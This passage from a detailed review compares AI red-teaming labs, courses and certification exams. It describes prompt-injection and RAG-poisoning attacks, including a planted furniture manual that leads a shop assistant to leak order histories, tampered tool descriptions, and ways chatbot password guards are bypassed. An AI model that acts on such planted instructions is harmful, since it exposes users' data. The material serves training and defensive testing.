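A course outline reveals little about depth, as COASP shows. EC-Council uses the same 10 module titles for three versions of the course. On the product page, each module takes 45 to 70 minutes, for a total of just over nine hours, though that may count only the video and not the labs. The brochure describes a five-day course. EC-Council's university teaches the modules over 10 weeks and tells students to expect about 13.5 hours of work a week, or 135 hours in total.

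A table that compares courses by topic can hide differences in how fully they cover each one. TCM Security's lesson on RAG poisoning lasts five minutes and 40 seconds, while OffSec gives attacks on RAG a whole module, but both courses would get a tick in the same row.

A course's quality is even harder to judge from its outline, which doesn't show whether the labs work, the explanations are correct or the instructor answers questions. An outline may also list material that doesn't exist yet. OffSec said it would add challenge labs, its larger practice exercises, to AI-300 in a future release, so early buyers paid for a course without them. Buyers should check that anything they particularly want is already available.

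A syllabus doesn't show whether anyone learned the material. EC-Council introduces its learning points with the words "what you will learn", but those are the provider's intentions. A learner could finish every module on indirect injection and still need a walkthrough to get from the bookcase manual to the order history. Learners usually first find that out in a practice lab.

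## How practice labs work and what the free ones offer

A lab for the bookcase attack could be a copy of the furniture shop's assistant with invented customers and an email tool that delivers only to a test inbox. Learners could attack it as often as they liked without harming anyone. To turn the copy into an exercise, the maker also has to define what counts as a successful attack, write software that detects one, and start each learner with a fresh copy.

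### The parts of a lab

Microsoft has published *AI Red Teaming Playground Labs*, which contains the 12 challenges from a class it teaches at the Black Hat security conference and the code that runs them. Each challenge has its own copy of a chat application. One file lists the challenges and their goals, and a script turns that file into a configuration for Docker, a program that runs software in isolated containers. An instructor can change a challenge by editing the file.

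Learners often exploit weaknesses in the software around the model. In Gandalf, a free game by the security company Lakera, players try to get a password out of a chatbot. *You shall not pass* (Mathys, 2023) explains that each level consists of the model's standing instructions, a guard that checks the player's message, and a guard that checks the reply. The simplest guards search for exact words, so they miss the password in any other form. On harder levels, a second language model reads the conversation and checks whether the password has leaked.

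In Gandalf, the flag is a password. A model can make up a convincing password, so the software needs to compare the player's answer with the real one. Labs with other goals need different checks. *Web LLM attacks*, a free topic in the online academy of the web security company PortSwigger, includes a lab where the learner must get a simulated user's account deleted. Software can confirm this by checking whether the account still exists.

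In some of Microsoft's challenges, the learner tries to get the model to produce harmful instructions or profanity, and success can't be confirmed by checking for a single string. At Black Hat, reviewers scored the submitted conversations and gave feedback. Microsoft tells people who try the labs at home to decide for themselves whether they have succeeded.

Resetting the lab matters most when an attack leaves something behind. A planted manual stays in the shop's document store, and an agent may keep notes from earlier conversations. If a learner plants a second manual and the attack works, either one could be the cause. So the lab has to restore the documents, the agent's memory and the customer accounts between attempts. For a simple chatbot, starting a new conversation is usually enough.

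### Why one success proves little

An ordinary vulnerable website usually responds the same way to the same request, but an attack on a language model can work in one chat and fail in the next. This is because the software usually picks each fragment of text at random, favouring the likelier ones. PortSwigger tested its lab solutions extensively but still warns learners that they may need to rephrase the prompts.

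Suppose an injection against the furniture assistant works 10% of the time, and the learner starts a new chat for each attempt. The chance that 20 attempts all fail is 0.9²⁰, or about 12%. If the lab gives out its flag after one success, about 88% of learners who try this weak attack 20 times will complete the exercise.

Researchers who measure attacks have the same problem. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) points out that if one success is enough, anyone can raise a jailbreak's success rate by trying more often. In a public contest that NIST, the US standards agency, helped to analyse, more than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts to hijack AI agents. At least one attempt worked against each of the 13 models, which reveals little about how hard any of them was to attack. *The Great Pretender* (2026) shows that measured success can fall sharply when an attack has to work up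 to ten times instead of once, because some prompts had passed by chance.

Repetition also shows which attacks are reliable. In other NIST experiments on hijacking agents, repeated attempts raised the average success rate from 57% to 80%, according to Weights & Biases, a company that makes tools for AI developers. If every attack had the same 57% chance of working on each attempt, three attempts would have raised the rate to 92%. The smaller rise suggests that some attacks nearly always worked and others hardly ever did.

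An attack that works 10% of the time is still worth reporting. If 100 customers ask about wall fixings, the planted manual would expose ten order histories on average. But the shop also needs to know the success rate, and a learner who stops after capturing the flag doesn't measure it.

The attack's success rate matters again when the shop checks whether its fix worked. An attack that succeeds 10% of the time has about a 12% chance of failing 20 times in a row even if the fix did nothing. The tester needs 29 failures in a row before that probability drops below 5%.

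Chance can also mislead learners about which techniques work. *Hacking Gandalf* (2026), a player's account of the game, describes a prompt that failed as often as it worked. Adding random punctuation seemed to help, though the player couldn't explain why. A prompt that works half the time has a one-in-eight chance of working three times in a row, so a change that does nothing can easily seem to help.

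Lab makers could deal with this by requiring an attack to work more than once. The table compares the usual check with one that runs the learner's attack in five new chats and requires it to work in at least three.

| How often the attack works | Chance of at least one success in 20 tries | Chance of at least three successes in 5 tries |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 88% | 1% |
| 50% | Over 99.9% | 50% |
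| 80% | Over 99.9% | 94% |

Learners could resubmit a weak attack, but even with 20 submissions, the 10% attack would have only about a 16% chance of passing the stricter check at least once. The free labs described below don't advertise a check like this, so learners have to repeat the attacks themselves. *Prompt Optimization and Evaluation for LLM Automated Red Teaming* (2025) recommends running each attack several times with no chat history. Commercial testing software is also starting to put more weight on whether attacks can be repeated. In October, the security company Dreadnode changed how its product grades one type of attack on agents, so that a success it can't reproduce no longer counts as critical, according to the company's *Release Notes* (2026).

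A lab's maker could also remove most of the randomness by having the software always pick the most likely fragment of text. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) accepts this as a useful control but argues that it hides the variation found in normal use. A learner who practised only on such a lab would be poorly prepared for the furniture assistant.

### Fixed models and hosted models

The lab's maker also has to choose between a model that learners download, which stays the same, and one that a company such as OpenAI hosts and may update.

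OWASP's *Basileak* uses a fixed model, a version of Falcon 7B (a small open model from 2023) trained to give in to 12 kinds of manipulation, such as false claims of authority. Learners collect flags over six stages. The model repeats a set refusal up to three times before it complies, which teaches learners to persist. The project rates the model 74.5 out of 100 for how reliably learners can exploit it.

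An instructor can use the same Basileak file next year and expect it to behave much the same way. But the model is already old, and its makers trained it to give in. Someone who practised only on Basileak might expect any chatbot to give in on the fourth request.

A hosted model is closer to what businesses use. TryHackMe's *AI risk doesn't care what your job title is* criticises rival training companies for simulating AI, because a simulation always gives the same output for the same input. This is a fair criticism of scripted chatbots, but it doesn't apply to downloaded models, whose answers also vary unless the maker turns the randomness off.

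The main drawback of hosted labs is that they can change without notice. *Hacking Gandalf* reports trying several published solutions to level 8, none of which worked. It couldn't establish whether the cause was new defences from Lakera, a change of model or chance. Mathys calls this final level "ever-evolving", so at least some of the changes are probably deliberate. That's fine in a game, but it could break an instructor's demonstration just before a class.

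The hosting company's safeguards can also interfere with the exercises. Microsoft switches off the safety filters in some of its challenges so that learners can concentrate on the attack. According to GitHub's *A free hands-on course on AI security*, the company's Secure Code Game keeps the hosted models' default safeguards for realism and lets players switch between models to compare them.

Students may also have to pay for the computing that labs use. Antisyphon Training's *Attacking and Defending AI*, an 8-hour recorded class, recommends a graphics card with at least 8 GB of memory for the labs, though students can rent one. The company's newer 16-hour class uses hosted models, so students need an OpenAI key and access to Microsoft's and Amazon's AI services.

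A fixed model is better for a first exercise because it doesn't change between sessions, so learners can compare attacks. They should move to a hosted model before testing a real product.

### The main free labs

OWASP's *AI Security References*, a catalogue of training, lists 13 sets of hacking challenges, 11 of them free. Most are at least partly suitable for beginners.

Gandalf is the easiest place to start because it needs only a browser, though only 8% of players in 2023 got past level 7. ITWeb Brainstorm's *Duelling with Gandalf the gatekeeper* (2026) puts the total number of players at a million. Players learn how to word a request and how filters fail, but the game has no documents to poison, tools to misuse or other users to attack.

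PortSwigger's labs are better preparation for testing the furniture assistant. A learner's *Walkthrough* lists four, on models with too much power, flaws in the interfaces a model can call, indirect injection through content that users post, and unsafe handling of the model's output. PortSwigger recommends listing the model's direct and indirect inputs, working out what data and interfaces it can reach, and then attacking those. It also advises developers to treat any interface the model can call as open to the public. Someone who already tests websites will find most of this familiar.

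OWASP's FinBot is a lab for practicing attacks on AI agents. *FinBot CTF Is Live* (OWASP, 2026) describes a simulated platform whose agents register suppliers, look for fraud, process invoices and send messages. The learner poses as a supplier, and malicious data from the supplier's account can reach the administrator's agents or other customers. Learners can also set up MCP tool servers and see how a tampered tool description affects an agent that trusts it. An earlier version covered only attacks that change an agent's goal. Of the free labs here, FinBot is the closest to the full bookcase attack, in which a supplier's text also controls a tool.

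For attacks on classifiers, Dreadnode's *Welcome to Crucible* describes challenges in which learners attack a model over the internet to get a flag. The eight categories include altered images and audio, evasion, model extraction and recovering training data, as well as prompt injection. Crucible is the best free practice for someone who has read about FGSM and wants to try it. NVIDIA's course, "Exploring Adversarial Machine Learning", also targets realistic machine learning systems, but OWASP's catalogue lists it as paid.

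TryHackMe gives beginners more guidance. Its path has 25 "rooms", which are short lessons, many with a practice system. Seven of the rooms are challenges. The module on prompts has three teaching rooms, on injection, jailbreaking and defence, followed by two challenge rooms. Learners also inspect model files for hidden backdoors. Some rooms are free, but the full path requires a subscription.

GitHub's game has six challenges. Unlike in most of the other labs, players who get a secret out of the model must then change the code and the model's instructions so that the attack fails but the application still works. Practice writing fixes is likely to help testers give developers better advice.

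The table shows what each lab runs on and how recently its maker or users showed signs that it was active.

| Lab | What the learner needs | Model | Signs of upkeep |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gandalf | Browser | GPT models in 2023, according to Mathys | Players active in June 2026 |
| Web LLM attacks | Browser | Hosted, which PortSwigger doesn't name | In OWASP's current catalogue |
| AI Red Teaming Playground Labs | Docker and a paid model account | Learner's choice; Microsoft suggests GPT-4o | Microsoft had added a second account option by March 2026 |
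| FinBot | Browser | Language models that OWASP doesn't name | New version in April 2026 |
| Basileak | A computer that can run a 5 GB model | Modified Falcon 7B | Now an OWASP project, in its fourth version |
| Crucible | Dreadnode account | Differs by challenge | Dreadnode fixed a login fault in late 2025 |
| TryHackMe's AI rooms | Browser; subscription for the full path | Live models that TryHackMe doesn't name | Full path announced in April 2026 |
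| Secure Code Game | GitHub's online code editor | Player's choice of hosted models | Third season |

Microsoft's labs are free to download, but learners pay to use the model. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and learners who choose a newer model may find the same challenge much harder. Makers seldom name the model behind a browser lab, so two people who use PortSwigger's labs a year apart can't be sure they attacked the same model.

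### Conference and short live classes

NVIDIA taught one of the earlier conference classes on attacking AI at Black Hat USA in 2023. The two-day class had more than 20 interactive notebooks and 200 slides, and went from basic numerical programming to evasion, poisoning, extraction and attacks on language models. NVIDIA's team admitted afterwards that "it was a lot." Students took the notebooks home to continue at their own pace.

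Microsoft first taught "AI Red Teaming in Practice" at Black Hat USA in 2024. Black Hat's *AI Red Teaming in Practice* (2025) lists three parts: ordinary software flaws in AI systems, flaws specific to AI, and harmful output. Students also study real vulnerabilities from Microsoft's products and how the company fixed them, material that outsiders would struggle to reproduce. The course certificate never expires. Microsoft later turned the introductory material into a free video series to go with the labs and kept the full version for the conference.

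Antisyphon Training's *Attacking, Defending, and Leveraging AI-LLM Systems* is a 16-hour live class that costs $825 to $2,745 and is scheduled for 16 and 17 February 2027 at a security conference. Students attack chatbots, RAG systems and agents in a local copy of a chat platform, and also learn to use AI in their own security work. An 8-hour recorded class costs $295 and covers many of the same attacks. Both lead to a certificate of completion. The recorded class is better value for someone who mainly wants the exercises, since the main advantage of the live class is access to two instructors who work in the field.

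### Free and paid material compared

Together, the free labs cover most of the attacks listed in the four paid syllabuses. They cover prompt injection especially well, and Crucible and FinBot cover much of the adversarial machine learning and agent work. The free labs offer less practice with cloud platforms and model servers, or with moving through a whole company's network as in OffSec's AI-300. Learners also have to combine the labs into a course themselves.

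*A Generative Security Application Engineering Curriculum* (2025) describes a university course that teaches the complete attack chain, from a planted document to a harmful action. Students poison a document in a RAG system. When a user asks about the Pokémon character Bulbasaur, the system retrieves the document and the agent runs the attacker's command. Commercial sites divide the subject into narrower exercises. PentesterLab's *AI Security* has 58, including several on flaws that leak one customer's data to another.

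Feedback is the clearest advantage of a good paid class. A flag shows that an attack worked, but not why it worked or whether a simpler one would have worked too. Students who took Microsoft's labs at a conference had their conversations reviewed, while home users get the same challenges without reviewers. But paying doesn't guarantee feedback, since recorded courses may also check only flags. Free labs with published solutions at least let learners compare methods afterwards.

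Free labs generally don't require a report, and the paid syllabuses give little space to reporting. A list of completed challenges is also weak evidence of skill, because AI now solves most stand-alone hacking puzzles at the first attempt, according to the security company OtterSec in *Announcing the Save CTFs Fund* (2026). Learners can practise reporting by writing up one FinBot attack as if for a client. They would repeat the attack 20 times from a clean start, record the model and date where they can, save the agent's tool calls, and propose a fix that doesn't depend on the model recognising the attack.

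## How the exams are built and marked

Examiners have to judge candidates on evidence such as a captured flag, which proves only that one attack worked once. OffSec and Hack The Box use practical exams, in which candidates attack a simulated company and write a report. EC-Council, GIAC and CompTIA use timed exams that mix multiple-choice questions with short hands-on tasks. Learn Prompting combines questions with live challenges.

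### The practical exams

Candidates for OSAI+ have 24 hours to attack a company network while a proctor supervises, then another 24 hours to submit a report. OffSec builds the network from ten machines. Six form two attack chains of three, and each chain has a single entry point from outside. Both chains lead to the same domain controller, the server that manages accounts and permissions across a Windows network. Candidates can reach a separate machine with an AI weakness once they have broken into either chain. The other two machines make the network more realistic, but have no deliberate weaknesses and earn no points. Candidates may consult any material and use any tool, including AI, but can't get help from other people.

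To earn full marks, candidates must submit a good report as well as the flags. OffSec expects enough detail for a competent reader to repeat every attack by copying and pasting, and it can cut a target's points to zero if the documentation is inadequate. It fails anyone who submits the report late and doesn't ask for missing screenshots. It also doesn't mark reports in the wrong file format, so a candidate could compromise every target and still fail for a reason that has little to do with skill at testing AI. Results arrive within ten business days.

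The COAE gives candidates more time. Hack The Box's *Introducing the new HTB Certified Offensive AI Expert (HTB COAE)* describes a 7-day assessment of a complex AI system and says candidates must write a commercial-grade technical report to pass. Diablo's *Academy Certifications*, a help page that predates the COAE, gives the company's general exam rules. Under those rules, the time limit covers both the attack and the report, and candidates must finish the whole learning path before starting the exam. To pass, they need an acceptable report and a minimum number of points, which varies by exam.

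Hack The Box hasn't published the COAE's minimum score. Its report template, *AI Security Assessment Report of Findings* (2026), has spaces for seven flags on three hosts. In the company's older exam for general penetration testers, candidates need 12 of 14 flags to pass, according to one candidate's *HTB CPTS Exam Review*. If the COAE requires the same proportion, candidates would need six of seven, but this is only a guess.

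The company doesn't mention proctoring for the COAE either. Belt's *Retex*, an account by a penetration tester who holds the certificate, describes the exam as unproctored. If so, an employer can't rule out that someone else did part of a candidate's work. An instructor reads the long report, which offers some protection, but a helper could have written that too.

Hack The Box gives more help to candidates who fail. According to Diablo's *Enterprise Certifications*, in its enterprise plans an instructor explains where the candidate fell short, usually within 20 business days, and the candidate has 14 days to start a second attempt. Candidates who don't submit a report lose the second attempt, so even those who are stuck have a reason to write up what they found.

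For each finding, Hack The Box's report template has spaces for the impact, a severity score, and short-, medium- and long-term fixes. The template from OffSec (2026) has a summary for managers and a walkthrough of each attack, including the prompts, but no heading for fixes. The furniture shop would probably find the Hack The Box report more useful, since it needs to know how to stop the attack as well as how the tester carried it out. Neither template has a space for how often an attack worked.

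### The question-based exams

EC-Council's COASP exam has 70 questions and lasts six hours. Some are multiple choice and others are performance-based, meaning the candidate carries out a task. Candidates need either two years' experience in information security or official EC-Council training. The application costs $100, which is included in the training fee. Candidates can book a remote proctor.

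EC-Council gives the pass mark as 70–80% on its sales page, but as 60–85% on its certification page, depending on the version of the exam. The certification page also names a different EC-Council exam in one paragraph, so the wider range may be standard text for all the company's exams.

GIAC's GOAA exam has 56 questions, lasts two hours and has a pass mark of 67%, or 38 right answers if every question counts equally. Candidates take it with a remote proctor or at a test centre. Some questions are hands-on tasks on virtual machines, a format GIAC calls CyberLive. The exam is open book, according to GIAC's instructions for its trial run.

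GIAC's forthcoming GAIPT exam will test attacks on AI. GIAC has said that the exam will be proctored and partly hands-on, but it hasn't announced the number of questions or the pass mark. GOAA is still the best guide to the format, although it tests attacks that use AI. GIAC says that GAIPT holders will be able to "find and exploit vulnerabilities in AI systems", but each of the seven exam objectives only requires candidates to "understand" a subject or "be familiar with" it. How strongly a pass demonstrates the ability to attack AI systems will depend on the number and difficulty of the hands-on tasks.

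CompTIA's *SecAI+* gives candidates 60 minutes to answer at most 60 questions, again a mix of multiple choice and performance-based. It costs $359, and candidates take it at a Pearson VUE test centre or online, according to ACI Learning's *CompTIA SecAI+*. The pass mark is 600 on a scale of 100 to 900. CompTIA scales scores to adjust for how hard the questions were, so the pass mark doesn't convert neatly into a percentage. Microsoft also scales its exam scores, and its *Exam scoring and score reports* says that 700 out of 1,000 may not mean 70% of the points.

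Candidates for Learn Prompting's professional exam, the AIRTP+, have 24 hours to answer 40 questions and complete two live challenges, and they can use their notes, according to *AI Red Teaming and AI Security Masterclass + AIRTP+ Certification*. The exam alone costs $299. Learn Prompting's *AI Red Teaming Professional Certification (AIRTP+)* gives no pass mark and doesn't mention proctoring. Learn Prompting's *AI Certification Exams* now lists only the AIRTP+, but an earlier version listed three levels of red-teaming exam, including the AIRTA+.

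The table compares the exams and divides the time by the number of tasks.

| Exam | Time | Tasks | Average time per task | Pass mark | Proctored |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSAI+ | 24 hours, then 24 for the report | 8 scored targets | 3 hours | 75 of 100 points | Yes |
| COAE | 7 days, probably including the report | 7 flags | 1 day | Not published | No, according to Belt |
| COASP | 6 hours | 70 questions | 5 minutes | 70–80% or 60–85% | Yes |
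| GOAA | 2 hours | 56 questions | 2 minutes | 67% | Yes |
| SecAI+ | 1 hour | Up to 60 questions | 1 minute | 600 on a scale of 100–900 | Yes |
| AIRTP+ | 24 hours | 40 questions, 2 challenges | Varies | Not published | Not stated |

Few people could carry out the attack, from the poisoned bookcase manual to the stolen order history, in two minutes or even five. Candidates can spend longer than the average on the hands-on questions in GOAA and COASP, since they will answer many of the others in seconds, but most of the hands-on questions probably test only one step of an attack. In the practical exams, candidates also have to find the steps and connect them.

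### How OSAI's points add up

The OSAI exam is marked out of 100 points. In the chains, each AI-focused machine is worth 15 points and each traditional one 10. The standalone AI machine is worth 15 and the domain controller 5. OffSec doesn't say how many of the six chain machines are AI-focused, but the points add up to 100 only if four are.

Subtracting the standalone machine and the domain controller leaves 100 − 15 − 5 = 80 points for the six chain machines. Six traditional machines would be worth only 60 points, and each AI-focused machine that replaces one adds 5. The 20-point difference means the chains contain four AI-focused machines and two traditional ones.

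The five AI-focused targets, including the standalone machine, are worth 15 points each, for a total of 75, exactly the pass mark. In principle, a candidate could pass without earning any points for conventional hacking. But a candidate may have to get past a traditional machine to reach an AI-focused one further along the chain, and could then probably collect the traditional machine's points too. OffSec doesn't publish the order of the machines or explain how it chose the pass mark.

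Candidates cannot pass through conventional hacking alone, because the two traditional machines and the domain controller are worth only 25 of the 75 points needed. The other 50 must come from the five AI-focused targets. Three of those are worth only 45 points, so a candidate has to compromise at least four to pass.

Candidates can't pass by completing only one chain either. The best possible chain has three AI-focused machines, worth 45 points, and the standalone machine and domain controller bring the total to 65. If each chain has two AI-focused machines and one traditional one, the maximum is 60. Candidates can submit the domain controller's flag only once, so completing both chains doesn't earn its points twice.

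The table shows how much a candidate can miss, assuming full marks for documentation.

| Targets missed | Score | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Both traditional machines and the domain controller | 75 | Pass |
| One AI-focused machine and one traditional machine | 75 | Pass |
| One AI-focused machine, one traditional machine and the domain controller | 70 | Fail |
| Two AI-focused machines | 70 | Fail |
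| All of a chain with two AI-focused machines and one traditional machine | 60 | Fail |

A candidate with exactly 75 points will fail if they lose any for a missing screenshot. Getting into each chain matters more than the marks for that step alone, because a candidate who can't get into one loses all three of its machines and fails, however well they do elsewhere.

### Deciding what to test

Exam designers usually base an exam on a job-task analysis, a study of what people in a job do, how often they do it and how much it matters. ASIS's *CPP Body of Knowledge* describes this process for a long-established credential for security managers. ASIS, a professional association, carried out a job analysis in 2019 and 2020, and the importance of each area determines its share of the questions. Under this approach, if AI penetration testers said that a third of their important work involved agents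 and tools, about a third of an exam's marks should come from agents and tools.

None of the providers has published a full job-task analysis for its AI exam, though CompTIA comes closest. CompTIA (2025) says it develops its exams from expert workshops and an industry-wide survey, and the company says more than 400 experts helped develop SecAI+. It publishes the resulting exam weights, which are 40% for securing AI systems, 24% for using AI in security work, 19% for governance and 17% for basic concepts. But it doesn't publish the survey, so outsiders can't check whether the weights match what practitioners said.

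GIAC has published an article called *Why a Job Task Analysis is the Foundation of Every Great Certification*, but according to its instructions for the GOAA trial run, the exam is based on the objectives of the SANS course SEC535. GIAC may also have done a job analysis. An exam based on a course can show that someone learned the material, but employers also need to know whether the course matches the job. OffSec, Hack The Box and Learn Prompting don't describe a job analysis for their AI exams. ISC2 has been more open about its analysis, though its exam isn't on general sale yet.

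A job analysis is also harder for a new occupation, because few people have done the work for long and their tasks keep changing. *Why is test content development so important?*, from the testing company PSI, describes a health credential whose makers repeat the full analysis every five years, which is longer than ChatGPT has existed.

Once designers have a list of tasks, they must decide how much of it one exam can cover. Question-based exams can cover more. COASP's 70 questions would allow seven for each of its ten modules if EC-Council divided them evenly. *CPENTv2 Exam Blueprint* lists the number of questions on each topic in EC-Council's general penetration testing exam, so candidates and employers can see what the company considers important.

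A practical exam with a few large targets can't cover as much. OSAI has five AI-focused targets for a course of 11 modules, and the COAE has seven flags for a path of 12. Hack The Box says the COAE tests adversarial machine learning, data poisoning, language models, applications, privacy and defence, which leaves about one flag for each. A certificate holder may have found one membership inference attack, for example, but the exam can hardly show whether they could find another in a different system.

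A practical exam can test decisions that are hard to put into a question, such as which machine to attack, when to give up on an approach and what to do with a stolen password. In SecAI+, the objective that deals most directly with attacks on AI requires candidates to examine the evidence of an attack and suggest controls. This is useful for the shop's own security staff, but someone could do it well without ever having carried out a prompt injection.

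### Setting the pass mark

A pass mark of 75% isn't necessarily stricter than one of 67%, because the first exam may have easier questions. Standard setting means choosing a mark that represents competent performance, and the Angoff method is one of the most widely used ways to do it. *Test Development Series*, from the health coach certification board NBHWC, describes a version in which a panel of experts imagines a candidate who is only just competent and estimates the chance that this candidate would answer each question correctly. The average of their estimates becomes the pass mark.

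Suppose an exam has three questions, and the panel's estimates are 90%, 60% and 50%. The barely competent candidate would get two of the three right on average, so the pass mark is 67%. If another version has harder questions, with estimates of 80%, 50% and 40%, its pass mark is 57%. Both marks represent the same standard, so EC-Council can reasonably use a range of pass marks. It says it rates the difficulty of every question and sets a separate pass mark for each version. Candidates can't tell in advance which mark will apply to them.

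Many exam-makers check the experts' estimates against a trial run. Splunk (2022), a data software company, gives its draft exams to qualified candidates, then checks how hard each question was and whether strong candidates did better on it than weak ones. Its experts set the pass mark only after this analysis. The *Exam Development Policy* of SISA, a payment security company that runs its own certifications, describes a similar order.

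GIAC ran a free trial of GOAA from 7 November to 12 December 2025 and didn't release the results until the exam went on sale in late January. It says it set the 67% passing score with a standard-setting study. EC-Council also says it uses trial runs, and its certification page still invites people to apply for a COASP beta exam.

OffSec doesn't explain how it chose 75 as the pass mark for OSAI. Its web exploitation exam has a pass mark of 85 out of 100, according to the *OSWE Exam Guide*, but OSAI isn't necessarily easier, since the targets are different. The same method could work for a practical exam. Experts would estimate how many of the eight targets a barely competent tester would compromise in 24 hours, and OffSec could compare their estimates with the results of a trial group. The company may have done this privately.

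Hack The Box and Learn Prompting don't publish a pass mark for their AI exams. On an older page for the AIRTP+, Learn Prompting says the badge lets recruiters know that the holder is in the "top 1%" of AI red teamers, but it gives no basis for the figure. A pass shows that someone reached a standard, but to rank that person against the whole profession, the company would also need to know how everyone else would score.

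### Consistent marking and luck

Two candidates who perform equally well should get the same result. Multiple-choice exams help ensure this because a computer marks every answer the same way. Marcham, Turnbeaugh and colleagues defend the format for workplace safety credentials in *Developing Certification Exam Questions* (2018) because scoring is consistent and quick. They suggest that critics in their profession are thinking of bad school exams and don't know how much work goes into certification questions. Penetration testers have a better objection, which is that recognising the right answer is easier than carrying out an attack.

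Candidates can also gain marks by guessing. If all of GOAA's questions had four options, a candidate who knew 56% of the answers and guessed the rest would score 67% on average. GIAC's hands-on tasks reduce this problem, because it's very hard to guess a working attack.

In a practical exam, software can check the flags, but a person has to judge the report. One marker may take a few points off for a missing command while another gives no points for that target. Providers could have two people mark the same reports separately and publish how often they agree on who passes. None publishes such a figure for its AI exam.

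Chance also affects results more when an exam has only a few tasks, because a single task that happens to suit a candidate can change the result. GIAC's *The Critical Role of Reliability in Cybersecurity Practical Exams* makes this argument for its own hands-on Applied Knowledge exams, which are separate from GOAA and GAIPT. GIAC reports a reliability above 0.9 for them, on a scale where 0 means that differences in scores are all due to chance and 1 means that they reflect only real differences between candidates.

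A simple model shows how large the effect could be. Suppose a strong candidate would succeed at 80% of the tasks an examiner might set and a weak candidate at 60%, and that success at one task doesn't affect the next. The table compares their chances of passing an exam with OSAI's eight targets and point values and an exam with 56 equally weighted questions. Both exams have OSAI's 75% pass mark.

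| Candidate | Chance of passing with OSAI's eight targets | Chance of passing with 56 equal questions |
|---|---|---|
| Strong (80% of tasks) | 69% | 86% |
| Weak (60% of tasks) | 25% | 1% |

With a second attempt at the eight targets, the weak candidate's chance of passing rises to about 43%. The real OSAI exam differs from this model in two ways. Its targets depend on each other, which makes luck matter more, because a candidate who can't compromise the first machine in a chain may never reach the next two. But compromising a machine takes several steps and often hours of work, so it is much stronger evidence of a candidate's ability than one right answer. OffSec could resolve this uncertainty by publishing a reliability figure like GIAC's, or at least the share of candidates who pass.

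### Accreditation and the government catalogue

An outside organisation can check how a provider runs its certifications, usually against ISO/IEC 17024, a set of general requirements for bodies that certify people. The standard dates from 2003, according to ANSI, the American standards institute, and deals with the quality, validity and impartiality of certifications. ANSI's accreditation board, ANAB, assesses certification bodies against it.

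CompTIA announced in 2026 that ANAB had accredited SecAI+. No other provider has announced accreditation for its AI exam. SecAI+, the only accredited exam in the group, also tests attacks on AI the least. Employers who want independent checks would therefore currently choose a different credential from those who want proof of hands-on attacks.

GIAC is an accredited certification body, but ANAB's accreditation applies only to particular certificates. GIAC listed 14 of these in 2024, including its general penetration testing certificate. GOAA didn't exist yet, and GIAC's pages for GOAA and GAIPT don't claim accreditation for either. GIAC presumably uses many of the same procedures for all its exams, which is a point in favour of the new ones but doesn't replace an outside check.

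The table shows what each provider has disclosed. None of them publishes a pass rate for its AI exam.

| Exam | Basis for the content | Basis for the pass mark | Accreditation |
|---|---|---|---|
| OSAI+ | Not explained | Not explained | None announced |
| COAE | Learning path | No pass mark published | None announced |
| COASP | Expert committee and trial run | Difficulty ratings for each question | None announced |
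| GOAA | Objectives of SEC535 | Standard-setting study | None announced for this exam |
| SecAI+ | Expert workshops and an industry survey | Not explained | ANAB |
| AIRTP+ | Not explained | No pass mark published | None announced |

A pass rate would help learners judge their chances before they pay if it came with the number of attempts and some information about candidates' experience. On its own, a low rate could mean that the exam is hard, that the course is poor or that many people try too early.

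Some courses also appear in a US government catalogue, and buyers could mistake a listing for approval. The website of the National Initiative for Cybersecurity Careers and Studies (NICCS), run by the cybersecurity agency CISA, lists training from hundreds of providers. One entry is for *Certified AI Penetration Tester*, a course and certification from the training company Tonex. The entry lists the course as intermediate with no prerequisites and doesn't describe the exam.

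NICCS "does not own, endorse, or manage" the courses it lists, according to CISA's *NICCS Training Frequently Asked Questions*. Its staff check that the organisation behind a course is legitimate and has a reputation for quality. The provider then matches its own courses to the job roles in the NICE Framework, the government's list of cybersecurity work. An entry therefore suggests that Tonex is a real training company, but NICCS has not vouched for Tonex's exam or certificate holders.

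### Whether people who pass do better work

Employers mainly want to know whether an exam is valid. *A Psychometrician's Guide to Smart Test Development*, by Kryterion, which runs exams for other organisations, describes validity as evidence for how people interpret a score, such as the belief that everyone who passes will perform to the expected standard. Exam rules can't provide this evidence, because a long exam with strict proctoring and a carefully chosen pass mark could still test the wrong things.

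Practical exams look more convincing because they resemble the job, though the resemblance is limited. An OSAI+ candidate knows that eight of the ten machines hold points, while the furniture shop's tester doesn't know whether there is anything to find. The tester also has to agree a scope with the shop, avoid harming real customers and persuade its engineers to fix the problem. None of this earns points in OSAI+, although the COAE does require advice on fixes.

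Comparing certificate holders with other testers wouldn't settle the question either. OffSec aims AI-300 at experienced penetration testers, and Hack The Box candidates must complete 12 modules before the exam. If holders did better work, their earlier experience or their persistence might explain it.

A better study would follow people who took the same exam, including those who failed. Each participant would test a copy of the same AI system, in which the researchers had hidden known weaknesses. Judges who didn't know the exam results would count the weaknesses found and rate the proposed fixes. If the exam measures the right skills, people with higher scores should do better, even among those with similar experience. The exam providers are best placed to run this study because they hold the scores of everyone who failed. None has published one for its AI exam, though OffSec has had little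 time to do so because candidates couldn't sit its exam until July.

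## Whether the courses build skill: candidates' accounts and teaching studies

Without studies of how certificate holders perform, the next evidence to check is learners' own accounts. The most detailed independent ones cover Hack The Box's AI Red Teamer path. They are useful for learning what is hard and how long the path takes, but they are much weaker evidence of whether anyone became a better tester.

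### Three learners on the Hack The Box path

Belt, whose real name is Felix Billières, finished the path and earned the COAE. Belt already had experience of penetration testing, hacking contests and research on MCP. Habits from that work, such as looking for misplaced trust and chaining small flaws into a serious one, worked much the same way on AI systems. The gradient mathematics behind attacks on classifiers was new to Belt, and the modules alone weren't always enough to explain it. When they weren't, Belt would look for an explanation elsewhere, then come back and write the attack again.

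In Belt's view, learners understand an attack such as FGSM only when they can write it in an empty notebook, not just run the lab's code. Belt also started building a set of attack tools and counts that among the best preparation for the exam. The account therefore shows that an experienced tester can pass the COAE with the path's help, but not how much the path contributed.

Two other security practitioners reviewed the path without the exam. *AI Red Teamer by HackTheBox review* gives each module a star rating, and 0xhackerfren comments on each one. The table lists their verdicts alongside the estimated study times.

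| Module | Estimated time | Stars (out of 5) | 0xhackerfren's view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fundamentals of AI | 8 hours | 4 | Solid survey, all theory |
| Applications of AI in InfoSec | 8 hours | 5 | Very applicable |
| Introduction to Red Teaming AI | 4 hours | 5 | Excellent introduction |
| Prompt Injection Attacks | 8 hours | 5 | Practical value |
| LLM Output Attacks | 8 hours | 5 | Highly relevant to real work |
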